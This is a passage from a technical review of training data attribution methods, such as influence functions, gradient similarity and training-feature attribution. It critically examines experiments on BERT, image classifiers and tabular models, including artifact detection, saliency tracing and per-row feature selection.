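For gradients of the last layer, part of that success follows from the form of the gradient. Each gradient is the product of a vector of errors and a vector of features, so the cosine between two gradients is the cosine between their errors times the cosine between their features. With two classes, the cosine between the errors is $+1$ if the labels agree and $-1$ if they differ. If the features are never negative, as is common, the top example always has the predicted label.

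The second test also conflicts with the comparison of dogs and fish, because a method that correctly reported a dog as the most helpful image for recognising a fish would fail it. These requirements describe an explanation that a user is likely to accept. They don't establish whether the example affected the prediction, which one can only check by retraining.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues made that check. They removed the top 50 or 500 training examples for each of 50 test inputs, retrained, and measured how far the probability of the original prediction fell. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews and language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). The language inference task had 10,000 training pairs. They computed the scores using only BERT's last layer.

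| Examples removed | Sentiment, top 50 | Inference, top 50 | Sentiment, top 500 | Inference, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nearest neighbours (Euclidean distance between features) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Influence functions | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Relative influence | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
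| Gradient cosine | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Representer points | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.23 |

With 500 examples removed, every method does far better than random removal, and simple retrieval of similar sentences is competitive with the gradient methods. With 50 removed, the advantage over random removal nearly disappears. The random removals have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so on language inference, removing the 50 most influential pairs had no more effect than removing 50 random ones. A person reads only ten examples, and the experiment gives little reason to think that the prediction depended on those ten.

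The nearest-neighbour rankings correlated only modestly with those of the gradient methods, so two quite different sets of 500 examples could each undermine the same prediction. Retrieving the neighbours took less than 0.0001 seconds per test sentence, compared with about five minutes for influence functions over BERT's top five layers.

### Where influence and saliency agree

Han and colleagues studied the same two tasks using influence scores for BERT's last four layers. They first removed 1,000 of their 10,000 training examples and retrained the model with five random seeds. The table shows the average change in the model's confidence in its original prediction, in percentage points.

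| Tenth removed | Sentiment | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supporting | −6.0 | −11.6 |
| Most opposing | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Scores nearest zero | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| Random | −1.7 | +0.1 |

Removing the supporting examples clearly had the expected effect. The evidence for the opposing examples is less convincing, especially for inference, where the difference from random removal is about as large as the uncertainty. The test again involved removing a large group, here 1,000 examples.

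They then compared influence with a saliency method that multiplies the gradient for each word by the word's numerical representation. If the two methods agree, deleting the word that most supports the prediction should change the list of influential examples more than deleting any other word. The next table shows how much of the top 0.1% of the list (ten examples) remained after each deletion.

| Word deleted from the test input | Sentiment | Language inference |
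|---|---|---|
| Most in favour of the prediction | 65% | 46% |
| Middle of the saliency ranking | 84% | 79% |
| Most against the prediction | 76% | 33% |

On sentiment, training examples that contained the most supportive word tended to have more influence, as expected. On inference, both patterns reversed. Han and colleagues suggest that single words often indicate the sentiment of a film review, while inference depends on how the words of two sentences relate, which a score for each word can't express. That is plausible, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which of the two explanations is better.

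A list of influential training examples can hint at how a model made a prediction. In one case, the model correctly predicted that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary." The training examples that most supported this prediction had nothing to do with offices or encouragement. In one, the premise and hypothesis were the same sentence, and in the others the hypothesis repeated some words from the premise. The examples that most opposed the prediction also repeated words in this way. So the model may have relied on shared words rather than the grammar of the passive voice.

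To measure this, Han and colleagues plotted each training pair's share of overlapping words against its influence and fitted a quadratic curve. A positive coefficient means that overlap is high at both ends of the list. The coefficient averaged about 3.3 (in thousandths) on test pairs written to expose this weakness and 0.65 on ordinary ones. They also added "not" to hypotheses that followed from their premises, so that the hypotheses no longer followed. The coefficient for shared words fell from 3.05 to 0.53, and the coefficient for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27. This is better evidence than the pattern alone, because the list changed when they deliberately changed the input. They still consider a pattern among the top examples necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it.

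Pezeshkpour and colleagues had less success with plain influence scores on the same weakness. When a model wrongly judged that one sentence followed from another, the average word overlap in the most influential training pair was 0.43, compared with 0.40 for random pairs. The top pairs by relative influence and by gradient cosine both averaged 0.55, and nearest neighbours averaged 0.56. The results don't contradict those of Han and colleagues, who fitted a curve to all the scores, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues used only the last layer and looked only at the top-ranked examples. But someone reading only the few most influential examples might have missed the pattern.

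### Small changes to the test image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, show that two nearly identical inputs with the same prediction can have different explanations. They trained the last layer of an Inception network on 1,000 photographs of roses and sunflowers, then altered 200 test images too slightly for a person to notice, without changing the predicted class.

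The influence formula makes the attack simple because the vector $H^{-1}g_i$ for training example $i$ doesn't depend on the test image. The test image affects the list only through its gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues computed how each pixel affects the combined influence of the top three training images, then moved every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers that influence. When the amount was 8 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five on average, and the scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. In one case, the network's confidence in the label "sunflower" rose, while the top training images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

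A tiny change to an image's pixels can cause a large change in the features that the last layer receives. When Koh and Liang altered training images to flip predictions, the pixels moved by less than 1% of the average distance between an image and the centre of its class, but the features moved by about that average distance.

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the method is broken. Both lists may correctly describe how the network would respond to changes in its training data. But a list for one image doesn't reliably carry over to similar images. Random noise changed the lists much less than the deliberate attack did. Even when the noise was slightly larger than the attack, the rank correlation was 0.8, so lists for ordinary inputs are steadier than the worst case suggests.

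The list of influential training examples depends on the trained model as well as on the input. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) proposes averaging the scores over several likely states of the model, and reports that these averages are much more stable than scores from a single state.

### Agreement between methods

The choice of method would matter less if different methods returned similar lists. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods from four families: those based on loss gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on five data sets and scored 1,000 documents for each combination.

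Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, and this varied little between models. The correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible, lower than Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found for BERT. Even within a family, the rankings agreed only moderately. Schoenegger and Roth read the retrieved documents and found that word-based methods often matched repeated phrases in the prompts, while methods based on gradients or internal states grouped documents that called for the same behaviour. For instance, they grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about a model's knowledge cutoff.

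Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Some pairs of methods did well on this test despite a weak rank correlation. They suggest that this may be why different methods perform similarly in practice, since the methods agree on the relative importance of documents even if their full rankings differ.

That reading is doubtful. Kendall's $\tau$, one of the rank correlations they report, is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The prediction test fits a weight for each test document, and the weight can be negative, so a completely reversed ranking counts as perfectly predictable. The accuracy for one test document is therefore roughly

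$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}.$$

An accuracy of 0.75 requires a $\tau$ of about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average $\tau$ is still close to zero, the two methods must agree on some test documents and rank in roughly opposite orders on others, so one method can't replace the other unless we already know which documents have reversed rankings.

### From a list to a claim about the prediction

Suppose the most harmful training emails for the bank's note are five genuine bank emails that somebody marked as spam. According to the scores, giving these emails slightly less weight should move the current filter's prediction for the note towards the inbox. If the list ranks emails by relative influence, these five have a large effect on the note relative to their effect on the filter overall, but other emails may affect the note more.

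Showing that the five emails caused the error requires removing them together, retraining several times, and comparing the result with that of removing five random emails. The experiments on BERT suggest that five emails may be too few to make a measurable difference. If the error persists, the emails may still belong to a larger group that caused it, and the next step is to remove more emails of the same kind.

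An email's absence from the list is weak evidence that it doesn't matter, because an email's influence scales with its residual, the gap between its label and the filter's prediction. A near-copy of the bank's note could rank low because the filter already fits it well.

The list also doesn't show which shared features of the five emails matter to the filter. The emails may share a sender, a greeting and the word "verify", and a reader will tend to pick whichever seems most suspicious. Koh and Liang had the same problem with their hospital patients. They needed feature influence to connect the four influential children to the variable that marked them as children.

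## Which parts of which training examples: training-feature attribution

In Koh and Liang's hospital model, feature influence helped trace the errors on children to the variable that marks a patient as a child. The data originally included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned to hospital within 30 days. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving only four for the model to learn from.

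The model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the child variable. A coefficient measures how strongly the model uses a variable, but not how few patients the model learned this from. In a linear model, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of coefficients, so a plain gradient saliency map of a misclassified child would have ranked the variable no higher.

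The influence scores were much clearer, with the four training children far more influential than any other patient. For the misclassified child that Koh and Liang chose at random, the three who had returned to hospital were strongly harmful, and the fourth was strongly helpful. One version of their paper reports that the child variable "contributed significantly" to the influence scores, and another reports that changing it had "by far the largest effect". Koh and Liang could check the answer because they had created the problem themselves, but they did so for only one child and did not retrain the model with the variable changed.

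Bacha and George (2025) write in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* that Koh and Liang computed the influence of pixels in order to poison training data, and that its potential as an explanation "was not recognized". The hospital case shows that Koh and Liang did recognise it, but they gave it only a couple of sentences, drew no heatmaps, and spent far more space on attacks.

Others had used feature influence as an explanation before 2025. In *Towards an Explainable Mortality Prediction Model*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict deaths in intensive care and averaged the feature influences over all training patients to get one importance score per feature for each prediction.

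This average loses more than the identity of the patients. Suppose we raise feature $k$ by the same small amount $\delta$ in every training example. A network with bias terms in its first layer can absorb the shift by adjusting the biases, so the retrained network treats each input as the old one treated an input with $\delta$ subtracted from feature $k$. Therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial L_{\text{test}}}{\partial x_{ik}} = -\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{test}}}{\partial x_{\text{test},k}}.$$

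The left side sums the feature influences over the training set, and the right side is gradient saliency on the test input with its sign reversed. The equation is exact if training reached a minimum with an invertible Hessian, no penalty applies to the biases, and the calculation uses no damping. To learn more than saliency shows, one has to keep the training examples separate or select some of them.

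### Finding artifacts in text

Training sets often contain artifacts, which are correlations between a feature and a label that exist only because of how people collected the data. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses training-feature attribution to find them. An artifact can be a single word or a pattern, such as two sentences that share most of their words.

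Their method has three parts. The first is a score that ranks the training examples for a given test input. The score is either relative influence or the Euclidean distance between examples, which doesn't use an influence function.

Next, a second score picks out the words that matter in each training example. One option is to differentiate the influence score with respect to the example's input, as in feature influence. Another is integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.

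The last step combines the results. For single words, the method takes the 10% of training examples at each end of the ranking, extracts the top word from each example, and counts how often each word appears. For patterns, a person looks at heatmaps of the examples. A third option skips the gradients and trains a simple classifier on word counts to tell the most influential examples from the least influential. The words with the largest weights are the explanation.

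They tested this on film reviews whose text included a numerical rating, such as "8/10". A model trained on 5,000 reviews relied on these numbers. When they changed the rating to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative reviews, 38% of the model's predictions flipped. For each of 100 test reviews with a rating, they checked whether a number from 1 to 10 was among the method's top five words.

The second test used HANS, a set of sentence pairs written to expose models that rely on shared words. Every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so highlighting words in the test pair can't reveal that overlap matters. The sentences in ordinary training pairs share only some words, so the researchers measured how often the top word from a training pair occurred in both of its sentences.

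| Method | Film reviews: rating in top five words | HANS: top word is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradient saliency on the test input | 64% | – |
| Integrated gradients on the test input | 78% | – |
| Nearest neighbours + gradient | 84% | 71.6% |
| Nearest neighbours + integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Nearest neighbours + word classifier | 99% | – |
| Relative influence + gradient | 98% | 37.9% |
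| Relative influence + integrated gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| Relative influence + word classifier | 48% | – |

The best method in each column uses no influence function. On film reviews, nearest neighbours with a word classifier found the rating in 99 out of 100 reviews and relative influence with a gradient found it in 98, which is effectively a tie. On HANS, both nearest-neighbour methods did about twice as well as the relative-influence methods. Relative influence without a word score reached 32% on HANS, and adding the gradient raised that by only about six percentage points.

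The comparison with saliency on film reviews is also uneven. Saliency had to find the rating in one review, while the combined methods used the 1,000 training reviews at the two ends of the ranking. The top two results still show that a summary of training examples can reveal an artifact very reliably, but not that the gradient of an influence score is the best way to produce that summary.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for unreported artifacts in a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech. They read the training tweets that most influenced the model's errors and noticed nothing odd. Highlighting words in those tweets picked out "white", "you", "is", "trash", the @ sign and the exclamation mark. Masking "white" changed the prediction for 33% of the tweets that contained it. Masking an exclamation mark changed the prediction for 7.6%, and masking a random word did so for 1.8%.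 Saliency on the misclassified tweets had produced a similar list, including "you" and the @ sign.

In a reading-comprehension data set, the most influential training examples for a test question often shared its form, such as "Is X the same as Y?" When researchers rewrote test questions of this kind as "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, only 23% of the answers changed.

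These checks confirm that the models depend on the wording, but masking or rewriting a test input can't show which training examples caused this dependence. The researchers say the biggest limitation of their approach is that it requires test inputs on which the artifact causes problems.

They also ran a small user study with nine graduate students. They planted artifacts in film reviews, such as a neutral adjective that occurred in positive training reviews, and gave the students ten misclassified reviews for each of three kinds of explanation. The students could also test the model on their own text.

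| Explanation | Artifacts identified | Tests of the model | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews, no highlighting | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients on the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews, words highlighted | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who saw whole training reviews mostly gave up early. The gap is large enough to be good evidence that long training examples are hard to use without highlighting. The advantage of highlighted training reviews over saliency is less certain, because the study had only nine participants, and they also spent more time and ran more tests when they had the highlighted reviews. The study did not include the nearest-neighbour methods that had done best on HANS.

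### A cue that the test input lacks

In the film reviews, the rating or planted word appeared in the test input, so saliency could find it. Suppose instead that almost every genuine bank email in the spam filter's training data contains the word "reference" followed by a customer number. The filter learns to treat the word as strong evidence that a bank email is legitimate. The bank's note has no "reference" line, so the filter sends it to the spam folder.

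In a linear filter, a word contributes its weight times its count, and the count of "reference" in the note is zero. A map of contributions will therefore highlight "verify" and "account", although the filter would have delivered the note if it had included a reference number. The gradient includes the weight of "reference", but also those of thousands of other absent words. The training emails that most support delivering the note are likely to contain "reference", and highlighting the important words in those emails can reveal it.

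Bacha and George built an example of this with images. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of training images of sheep, then fine-tuned a network to tell sheep from cows. The test images had no square, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM, a common saliency method that marks the image regions most important to a class, mainly highlighted the sheep. They then scored the training images by gradient similarity. The most influential ones showed sheep with the red square, and a heatmap of a training image highlighted the square.

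Bacha and George's example shows the limits of explaining an error from the misclassified image alone. It does not show that saliency methods can't find such shortcuts. The training images of sheep contain the red square, so Grad-CAM could highlight it there, but Bacha and George do not report trying this. Training data attribution helps by selecting which training images to examine, which is useful when there are thousands of them and nobody knows what to look for.

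Results with Grad-CAM also may not carry over to other saliency methods. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2022) reports that some popular configurations of these methods do poorly on simple shortcuts in text, while a method often judged too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT.

### The gradient of a cosine

For a training image $x_i$ and a test image, let $g_i$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ be the loss gradients with respect to the network's parameters, and let $\hat g$ denote a gradient scaled to length 1. Bacha and George's example score is the cosine $c = \hat g_{\text{test}}\cdot\hat g_i$. Their heatmap is the derivative of $c$ with respect to each pixel of the training image:

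$$\nabla_{x_i} c = \frac{1}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z_i)\big]^{\top}\big(\hat g_{\text{test}} - c\,\hat g_i\big).$$

Feature influence multiplies the same matrix of mixed derivatives by $-\frac1n H^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$. The cosine version leaves out the inverse Hessian and subtracts the part of the test gradient that points along the training gradient. A pixel that changes the length of the training gradient but not its direction therefore gets a score of zero.

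They chose the cosine because it needs less computation and had done best in Hanawa and colleagues' tests of similarity-based explanations. They also tried influence functions but found the results less satisfactory than expected. For one test image, the top ten training images by cosine looked similar to it, while influence functions returned many odd-looking ones. The odd-looking images may still be the ones that mattered most, so the comparison shows only which list people find easier to understand.

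Bacha and George motivate the approach with a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared weights. In their example, all training inputs but one lie on the first axis, so a single example provides all the information about the second feature. The prediction for a test input on the second axis splits exactly into parts for each feature $k$ of each training example $i$:

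$$\hat y_{\text{test}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} y_i\,x_{ik}\,\big(e_k^{\top}(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}x_{\text{test}}\big),$$

where $e_k$ selects feature $k$. Every term is zero except the one for the second feature of the informative example, which receives the whole prediction.

This answer is sensible, but their method for networks would not produce it. With training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labeled 1, and $\lambda = 1$, both fitted weights are 1/2, so the prediction for a test input of (0, 1) is 1/2. If the test label is also 1, the informative example gets the following scores.

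| Score for the training example (0, 1) | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Exact split of the prediction | 0 | 1/2 |
| Feature influence on the prediction | −1/4 | 0 |
| Gradient of the cosine | 0 | 0 |
| Actual change after setting the feature to zero and retraining | 0 | −1/2 |

If the second feature has the value $u$, the retrained model predicts $u/(u^2+1)$, which peaks at $u = 1$. The slope there is zero, although the whole prediction depends on the feature. It is exactly zero only because of the numbers chosen here. A weaker penalty would make it negative, and a stronger one positive.

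The values for the cosine are zero because the two gradients already point in the same direction, so the cosine is at its maximum of 1 and no small change can raise it. A training image whose gradient pointed in exactly the same direction as the test image's would likewise have a blank heatmap. Real image pairs rarely match so closely, but the example shows that the heatmap measures sensitivity, whereas the ridge regression measures contribution.

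The raw heatmaps are also noisy. Bacha and George smooth them by averaging the maps from 50 copies of the training image, each with random noise added. A vision transformer gives blocky maps because it cuts its input into squares of 16 by 16 pixels.

They also show that the map for a training image depends on the test image. In a photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlights the person for a test image labelled "person" and the dog for one labelled "dog". But an ordinary saliency map of the photograph, computed once for each class, might show the same difference. Different maps for two test images of the same class would be better evidence that the explanation is specific to the test image.

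### Do the highlighted pixels matter?

To test their heatmaps, Bacha and George trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and set the rest aside. For each of 50 test images, they chose the 20 set-aside images with the highest cosine score. They kept only the highest-ranked pixels of each image, replaced the others with the average pixel value, and trained the network on the result for one step. If the heatmap is right, this step should lower the loss on the test image more than a step on an image where the pixels to keep were chosen at random.

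| Pixels kept | Change in test loss, random pixels | Change in test loss, top pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 30% | +0.074 | −0.042 | −0.116 (−0.164 to −0.068) |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
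| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

The top pixels do better than random ones at every level up to 60%. The gap is largest at 20%, and at 70% the interval includes zero. The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the 1,000 image pairs as independent even though each test image appears in 20 of them.

The middle columns are harder to interpret. Training on only the top 10% of pixels lowers the loss by 0.156, but the top 30% lowers it by only 0.042, and even the top 70% lowers it by less than half as much as the full image. If the heatmap marked the pixels responsible for the effect, keeping more of them should bring the result steadily closer to that of the full image. When random pixels are kept instead, training on the image can make the test loss worse. Blanking out pixels evidently has a large effect of its own. Heatmaps also tend to select connected regions, while random pixels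 are scattered, so part of the advantage may come from keeping a recognisable piece of the image. Comparing the top pixels with a randomly placed region, or with an ordinary saliency map of the training image, would separate these explanations.

Another limitation is that the experiment measures how the trained network would respond to one more training step, not which pixels led to a prediction. The network had never trained on the set-aside images, so they can't have caused any of its predictions. To find out which pixels did lead to a prediction, one would have to alter the highlighted pixels in the training set and retrain several times, because results vary randomly between runs.

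A second experiment comes closer, because Bacha and George added a known cause of errors to the training data. They put a coloured square on between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs, trained a new network for each of 17 proportions, and tested it on ships with the same square. As the proportion rose, the networks mistook more of these ships for dogs, and a growing share of the top pixels in the most harmful training images fell inside the square. That share may have grown partly because more of the selected images contained a square. The heatmaps for each proportion also came from only five test images.

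### Splitting the score in other ways

The hospital case has also become a general test of training data attribution. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) put a fixed mark on some training images of one class and on test images of the other classes. They keep the marked test images that the network assigns to the marked class, and check whether the top-ranked training image carries the mark. A random ranking would succeed about 3% of the time. The test checks only the choice of image, so a method could pass it and still highlight the wrong part of the image.

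Their own method replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine, which expresses the score of a class as a weighted sum over training images. Each term contains the dot product of two feature vectors,

$$f(x_i)^{\top}f(x_{\text{test}}) = \sum_m f_m(x_i)\,f_m(x_{\text{test}}),$$

so one can trace it back to the pixels of either image and show matching regions in both. Most training images get a weight of zero, and removing one of those leaves the support vector machine unchanged. But this holds for the substitute model. As with representer points, an image's share of the prediction is not an estimate of what would happen if the original network trained without it.

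Pixels mean little on their own, which is one reason to divide influence among larger units. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* introduces MOSAIC, a method for models that process images and text. It first trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's internal state at each position as a few active "latents", which ideally correspond to recognisable concepts. Let $r_{tj}$ be the activation of latent $j$ at position $t$ of a training example, where a position is a piece of text or a patch of the image. With $C$ for the approximate curvature from EK-FAC, the latent's contribution at that position is

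$$-\,r_{tj}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial r_{tj}}\Big(g_{\text{test}}^{\top}C^{-1}g_i\Big).$$

Adding up the contributions within an image region or a phrase gives that region or phrase's share of the training example's influence. Each contribution is the gradient times the feature's value, so an inactive latent always gets zero. The ridge regression shows that an important feature can get zero too.

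In one experiment on questions about images, switching off the 256 latents with the highest influence scores changed 38.3% of a model's answers, compared with 8.3% for the 256 most active latents. The scores therefore identify latents that affect the model's current answers. Testing whether the selected training examples taught the model to use those latents would require changing the examples and retraining the model.

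## Why the model attends to a feature, and which features to keep

*Pair the Dots* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) traces the saliency of a test word, such as "verify" in the bank's note, back to training examples and to individual words in those examples.

### Saliency as the observable

The observable can be any differentiable function of the parameters, as in *Concept Influence* (2026), and Meng and colleagues use the saliency of a word. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers $e$, its embedding. If $S_y$ is the probability that the model gives to label $y$, the saliency of the word is the gradient

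$$w = \nabla_e S_y(e,\hat\theta).$$

Saliency depends on the parameters, so it shifts when a training example $z$ gets extra weight $\varepsilon$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dw}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = (\nabla_\theta w)^{\top}\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\nabla_\theta w^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta w$ is a mixed second derivative of the model's output with respect to the test word and the parameters. In feature influence, the mixed derivative is on the training side instead. Since $w$ has one entry per embedding dimension, Meng and colleagues sum the entries to get one score per word.

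A training example's influence on a saliency score can differ from its influence on the prediction. In a linear model, the saliency of a feature is its weight. The regression with three points predicts 7/3 for a test input of (1, 1), and the influence estimates for that input are as follows.

| Example removed | Change in the prediction at (1, 1) | Change in the saliency of the first feature |
|---|---|---|
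| A | −1/9 | −2/9 |
| B | −1/9 | +1/9 |
| C | +2/9 | +1/9 |

Training examples A and B support the prediction equally, but A makes the model rely more on the first feature and B makes it rely less. A list of influential examples for the prediction would not show this difference.

To find out which word in a training example matters, Meng and colleagues replace word $x_t$ with the placeholder that the model uses for unknown words. If $\tilde z_t$ is the altered example, the word's score is

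$$-\nabla_\theta w^{\top}H^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)-\nabla_\theta L(\tilde z_t,\hat\theta)\big).$$

This is the earlier formula for replacing an example, with the sign reversed, so a positive score means that the training word's presence raises the test word's saliency. Computing the scores requires a separate gradient for each training word.

### A positive word in a negative review

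Meng and colleagues illustrate the method with a sentence from a collection of film reviews. It begins "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" and then recommends lowering one's expectations. The model labelled it positive, and the most salient word for that label was "best".

Meng and colleagues then ranked the training sentences by their influence on the saliency of "best". Four of the top five contain the word, and the fifth calls a film one of the greatest. Some use "best" as praise, as in "another best of the year selection", but another begins "the best way to describe it", where the word doesn't describe quality. They conclude that the model can't fully separate the two senses. When they repeated the analysis for the correct label, the most important words in the retrieved sentences included "below", "lower" and "minimum".

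The explanation is plausible, but Meng and colleagues don't compare their method with a keyword search for "best", which would also return sentences with both senses. They also don't report a direct test of the explanation, which would involve replacing "best" in the retrieved sentences, retraining several times, and checking whether the word becomes less salient in the test sentence.

They did retrain BERT for another purpose, using altered training data. For each of 25,000 test reviews from IMDB, a film website, they replaced words in training reviews with synonyms chosen to draw the model's attention away from the word it should rely on. Retraining with one altered review per test review cut accuracy from 93.2% to 68.1%, and retraining with ten cut it to 2.1%.

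These numbers are less informative than they look. The training set also has 25,000 reviews, so one alteration per test review could affect a large part of it. There was also no comparison with randomly chosen synonyms. An accuracy of 2.1% on a two-class task means the model learned almost exactly the reverse of the right rule, which is hard to explain by synonyms in correctly labelled reviews. The published formula for choosing synonyms also seems to have the wrong sign, because it selects the change that raises saliency most, although the aim is to lower it.

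In the opposite experiment, Meng and colleagues added altered reviews meant to correct the model's errors on a development set. At best, this raised test accuracy by about one percentage point. Both experiments measured accuracy, not saliency, so they don't show that the selected training words caused the model to attend to anything. The evidence for that claim consists of the chosen examples.

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) used BERT and an image network to show that influence fades over training time, even when training involves no randomness. They consider this a clear limit on how well influence scores can predict the result of retraining, which is a general reason for caution about the scores on BERT.

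Artelt and Hammer (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, designed a more direct test for a related problem. Their explanation is the cost of recourse, meaning how much a rejected loan applicant would have to change to be accepted. They avoid the Hessian by training on one example at a time and recording how the explanation changes after each step. To evaluate the scores, they remove up to 30% of the training examples, starting with the most influential, retrain the network and measure the cost of recourse again. This checks the same quantity that the scores are supposed to explain. (Artelt and Hammer write that they know of no earlier work on the question, but *Pair the Dots* had appeared four years before.)

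### What the scores inherit from saliency

Tracing a saliency score to the training examples that caused it is useful only if the score is meaningful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that gradient methods measure associations, which one can read as causal effects only under assumptions that people rarely state. The formula can support the claim that some reviews raise a certain derivative, but saying that they made the model "attend to" a word requires the further assumption that the derivative measures attention.

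Adding up the entries of the gradient is a weak point. The sum is the rate at which the probability changes when every coordinate of the embedding rises by the same amount, a direction with no special meaning. A word with the gradient (3, −3) scores 0, while a word with the smaller gradient (1, 0) scores 1. Multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding, as Han and colleagues did, at least uses the direction of the word's own embedding. Meng and colleagues chose the plain gradient because they needed a differentiable saliency score, but gradient times embedding is differentiable too.

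Using a probability as the output causes another problem. In the logistic spam filter, let $p$ be the predicted probability of spam. The saliency of word $k$ is $w_k = p(1-p)\theta_k$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta w_k = p(1-p)\big[e_k + (1-2p)\,\theta_k\,x\big],$$

where $e_k$ is a vector with a 1 for word $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The first term describes a change in the word's weight. The second describes a change in the filter's confidence about the whole email. If some training emails raise $p$ from 0.95 to 0.99 without changing the weight of "verify", the saliency of "verify" falls by 79%. The formula would report that these emails made the filter attend less to the word, when they only made it more confident. Using the score $\theta^{\top}x$ as the output removes the second term.

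Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, found that many widely used saliency methods for images give nearly the same map for every class label. Tracing such a map to the training data would also give nearly the same answer for every class. The plain gradient has a milder version of this problem. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient for one class is exactly minus the gradient for the other. Asking why a word is evidence for the wrong label therefore gives the same answer as asking why it is evidence against the right one.

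Saliency methods may also be unreliable. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reviews a benchmark that removes the most salient features and retrains the model. Several methods did little better on it than random rankings. The paper also cites work showing that imperceptible changes to an image can alter its saliency map. Ghorbani and colleagues' attack showed a similar weakness in Koh and Liang's influence scores, so both parts of a score that combines saliency and influence could be sensitive to such changes.

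*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) warns that deleting tokens may test how a model handles unnatural text instead of how much information the tokens carry. In the word-erasure formula, the altered sentence may have a large gradient simply because the model has rarely seen the placeholder. Replacing the word with several ordinary alternatives and averaging the results would reduce this effect.

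### Dropping features that raise the validation loss

Influence can also help decide which features a model should use. *DIWIFT* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applies it to tables, in which each row is an example and each column a feature. Ordinary feature selection removes whole columns, but DIWIFT selects features separately for each row, because a person's age may matter for one loan application and be irrelevant to another.

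It starts from the feature influence of training row $i$ on the loss of a single validation example and adds this up over the $m$ examples of the validation set:

$$\phi_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta L(z_j,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

This is a list with one entry $\phi_{ik}$ per feature. Deleting feature $k$ means setting its value to zero, which changes it by $-x_{ik}$. Apart from a factor of $1/n$, the estimated change in validation loss is therefore

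$$-\phi_{ik}\,x_{ik}.$$

If the product $\phi_{ik}x_{ik}$ is positive, deleting the feature should lower the validation loss, so the rule is to keep a feature only if the product is negative. Liu and colleagues scale all features to lie between 0 and 1, so the product has the same sign as $\phi_{ik}$ whenever $x_{ik}$ is nonzero.

One can't apply this rule to a new row, because $\phi_{ik}$ depends on the row's label. Liu and colleagues therefore train a second network to choose the features. It reads a row and gives each feature a probability $p_{ik}$ of being kept, using self-attention, a mechanism that lets the network judge each feature in the light of the others. Its training objective is to minimise

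$$\sum_{i}\sum_{k:\,x_{ik}>0}\phi_{ik}\,p_{ik},$$

which rewards it for keeping features with negative influence and dropping those with positive influence. During training, the rows are multiplied by the current probabilities and the influences recomputed. A temperature setting gradually pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues then train the prediction model further on the selected features, and the selection network also filters each new row before the model makes its prediction.

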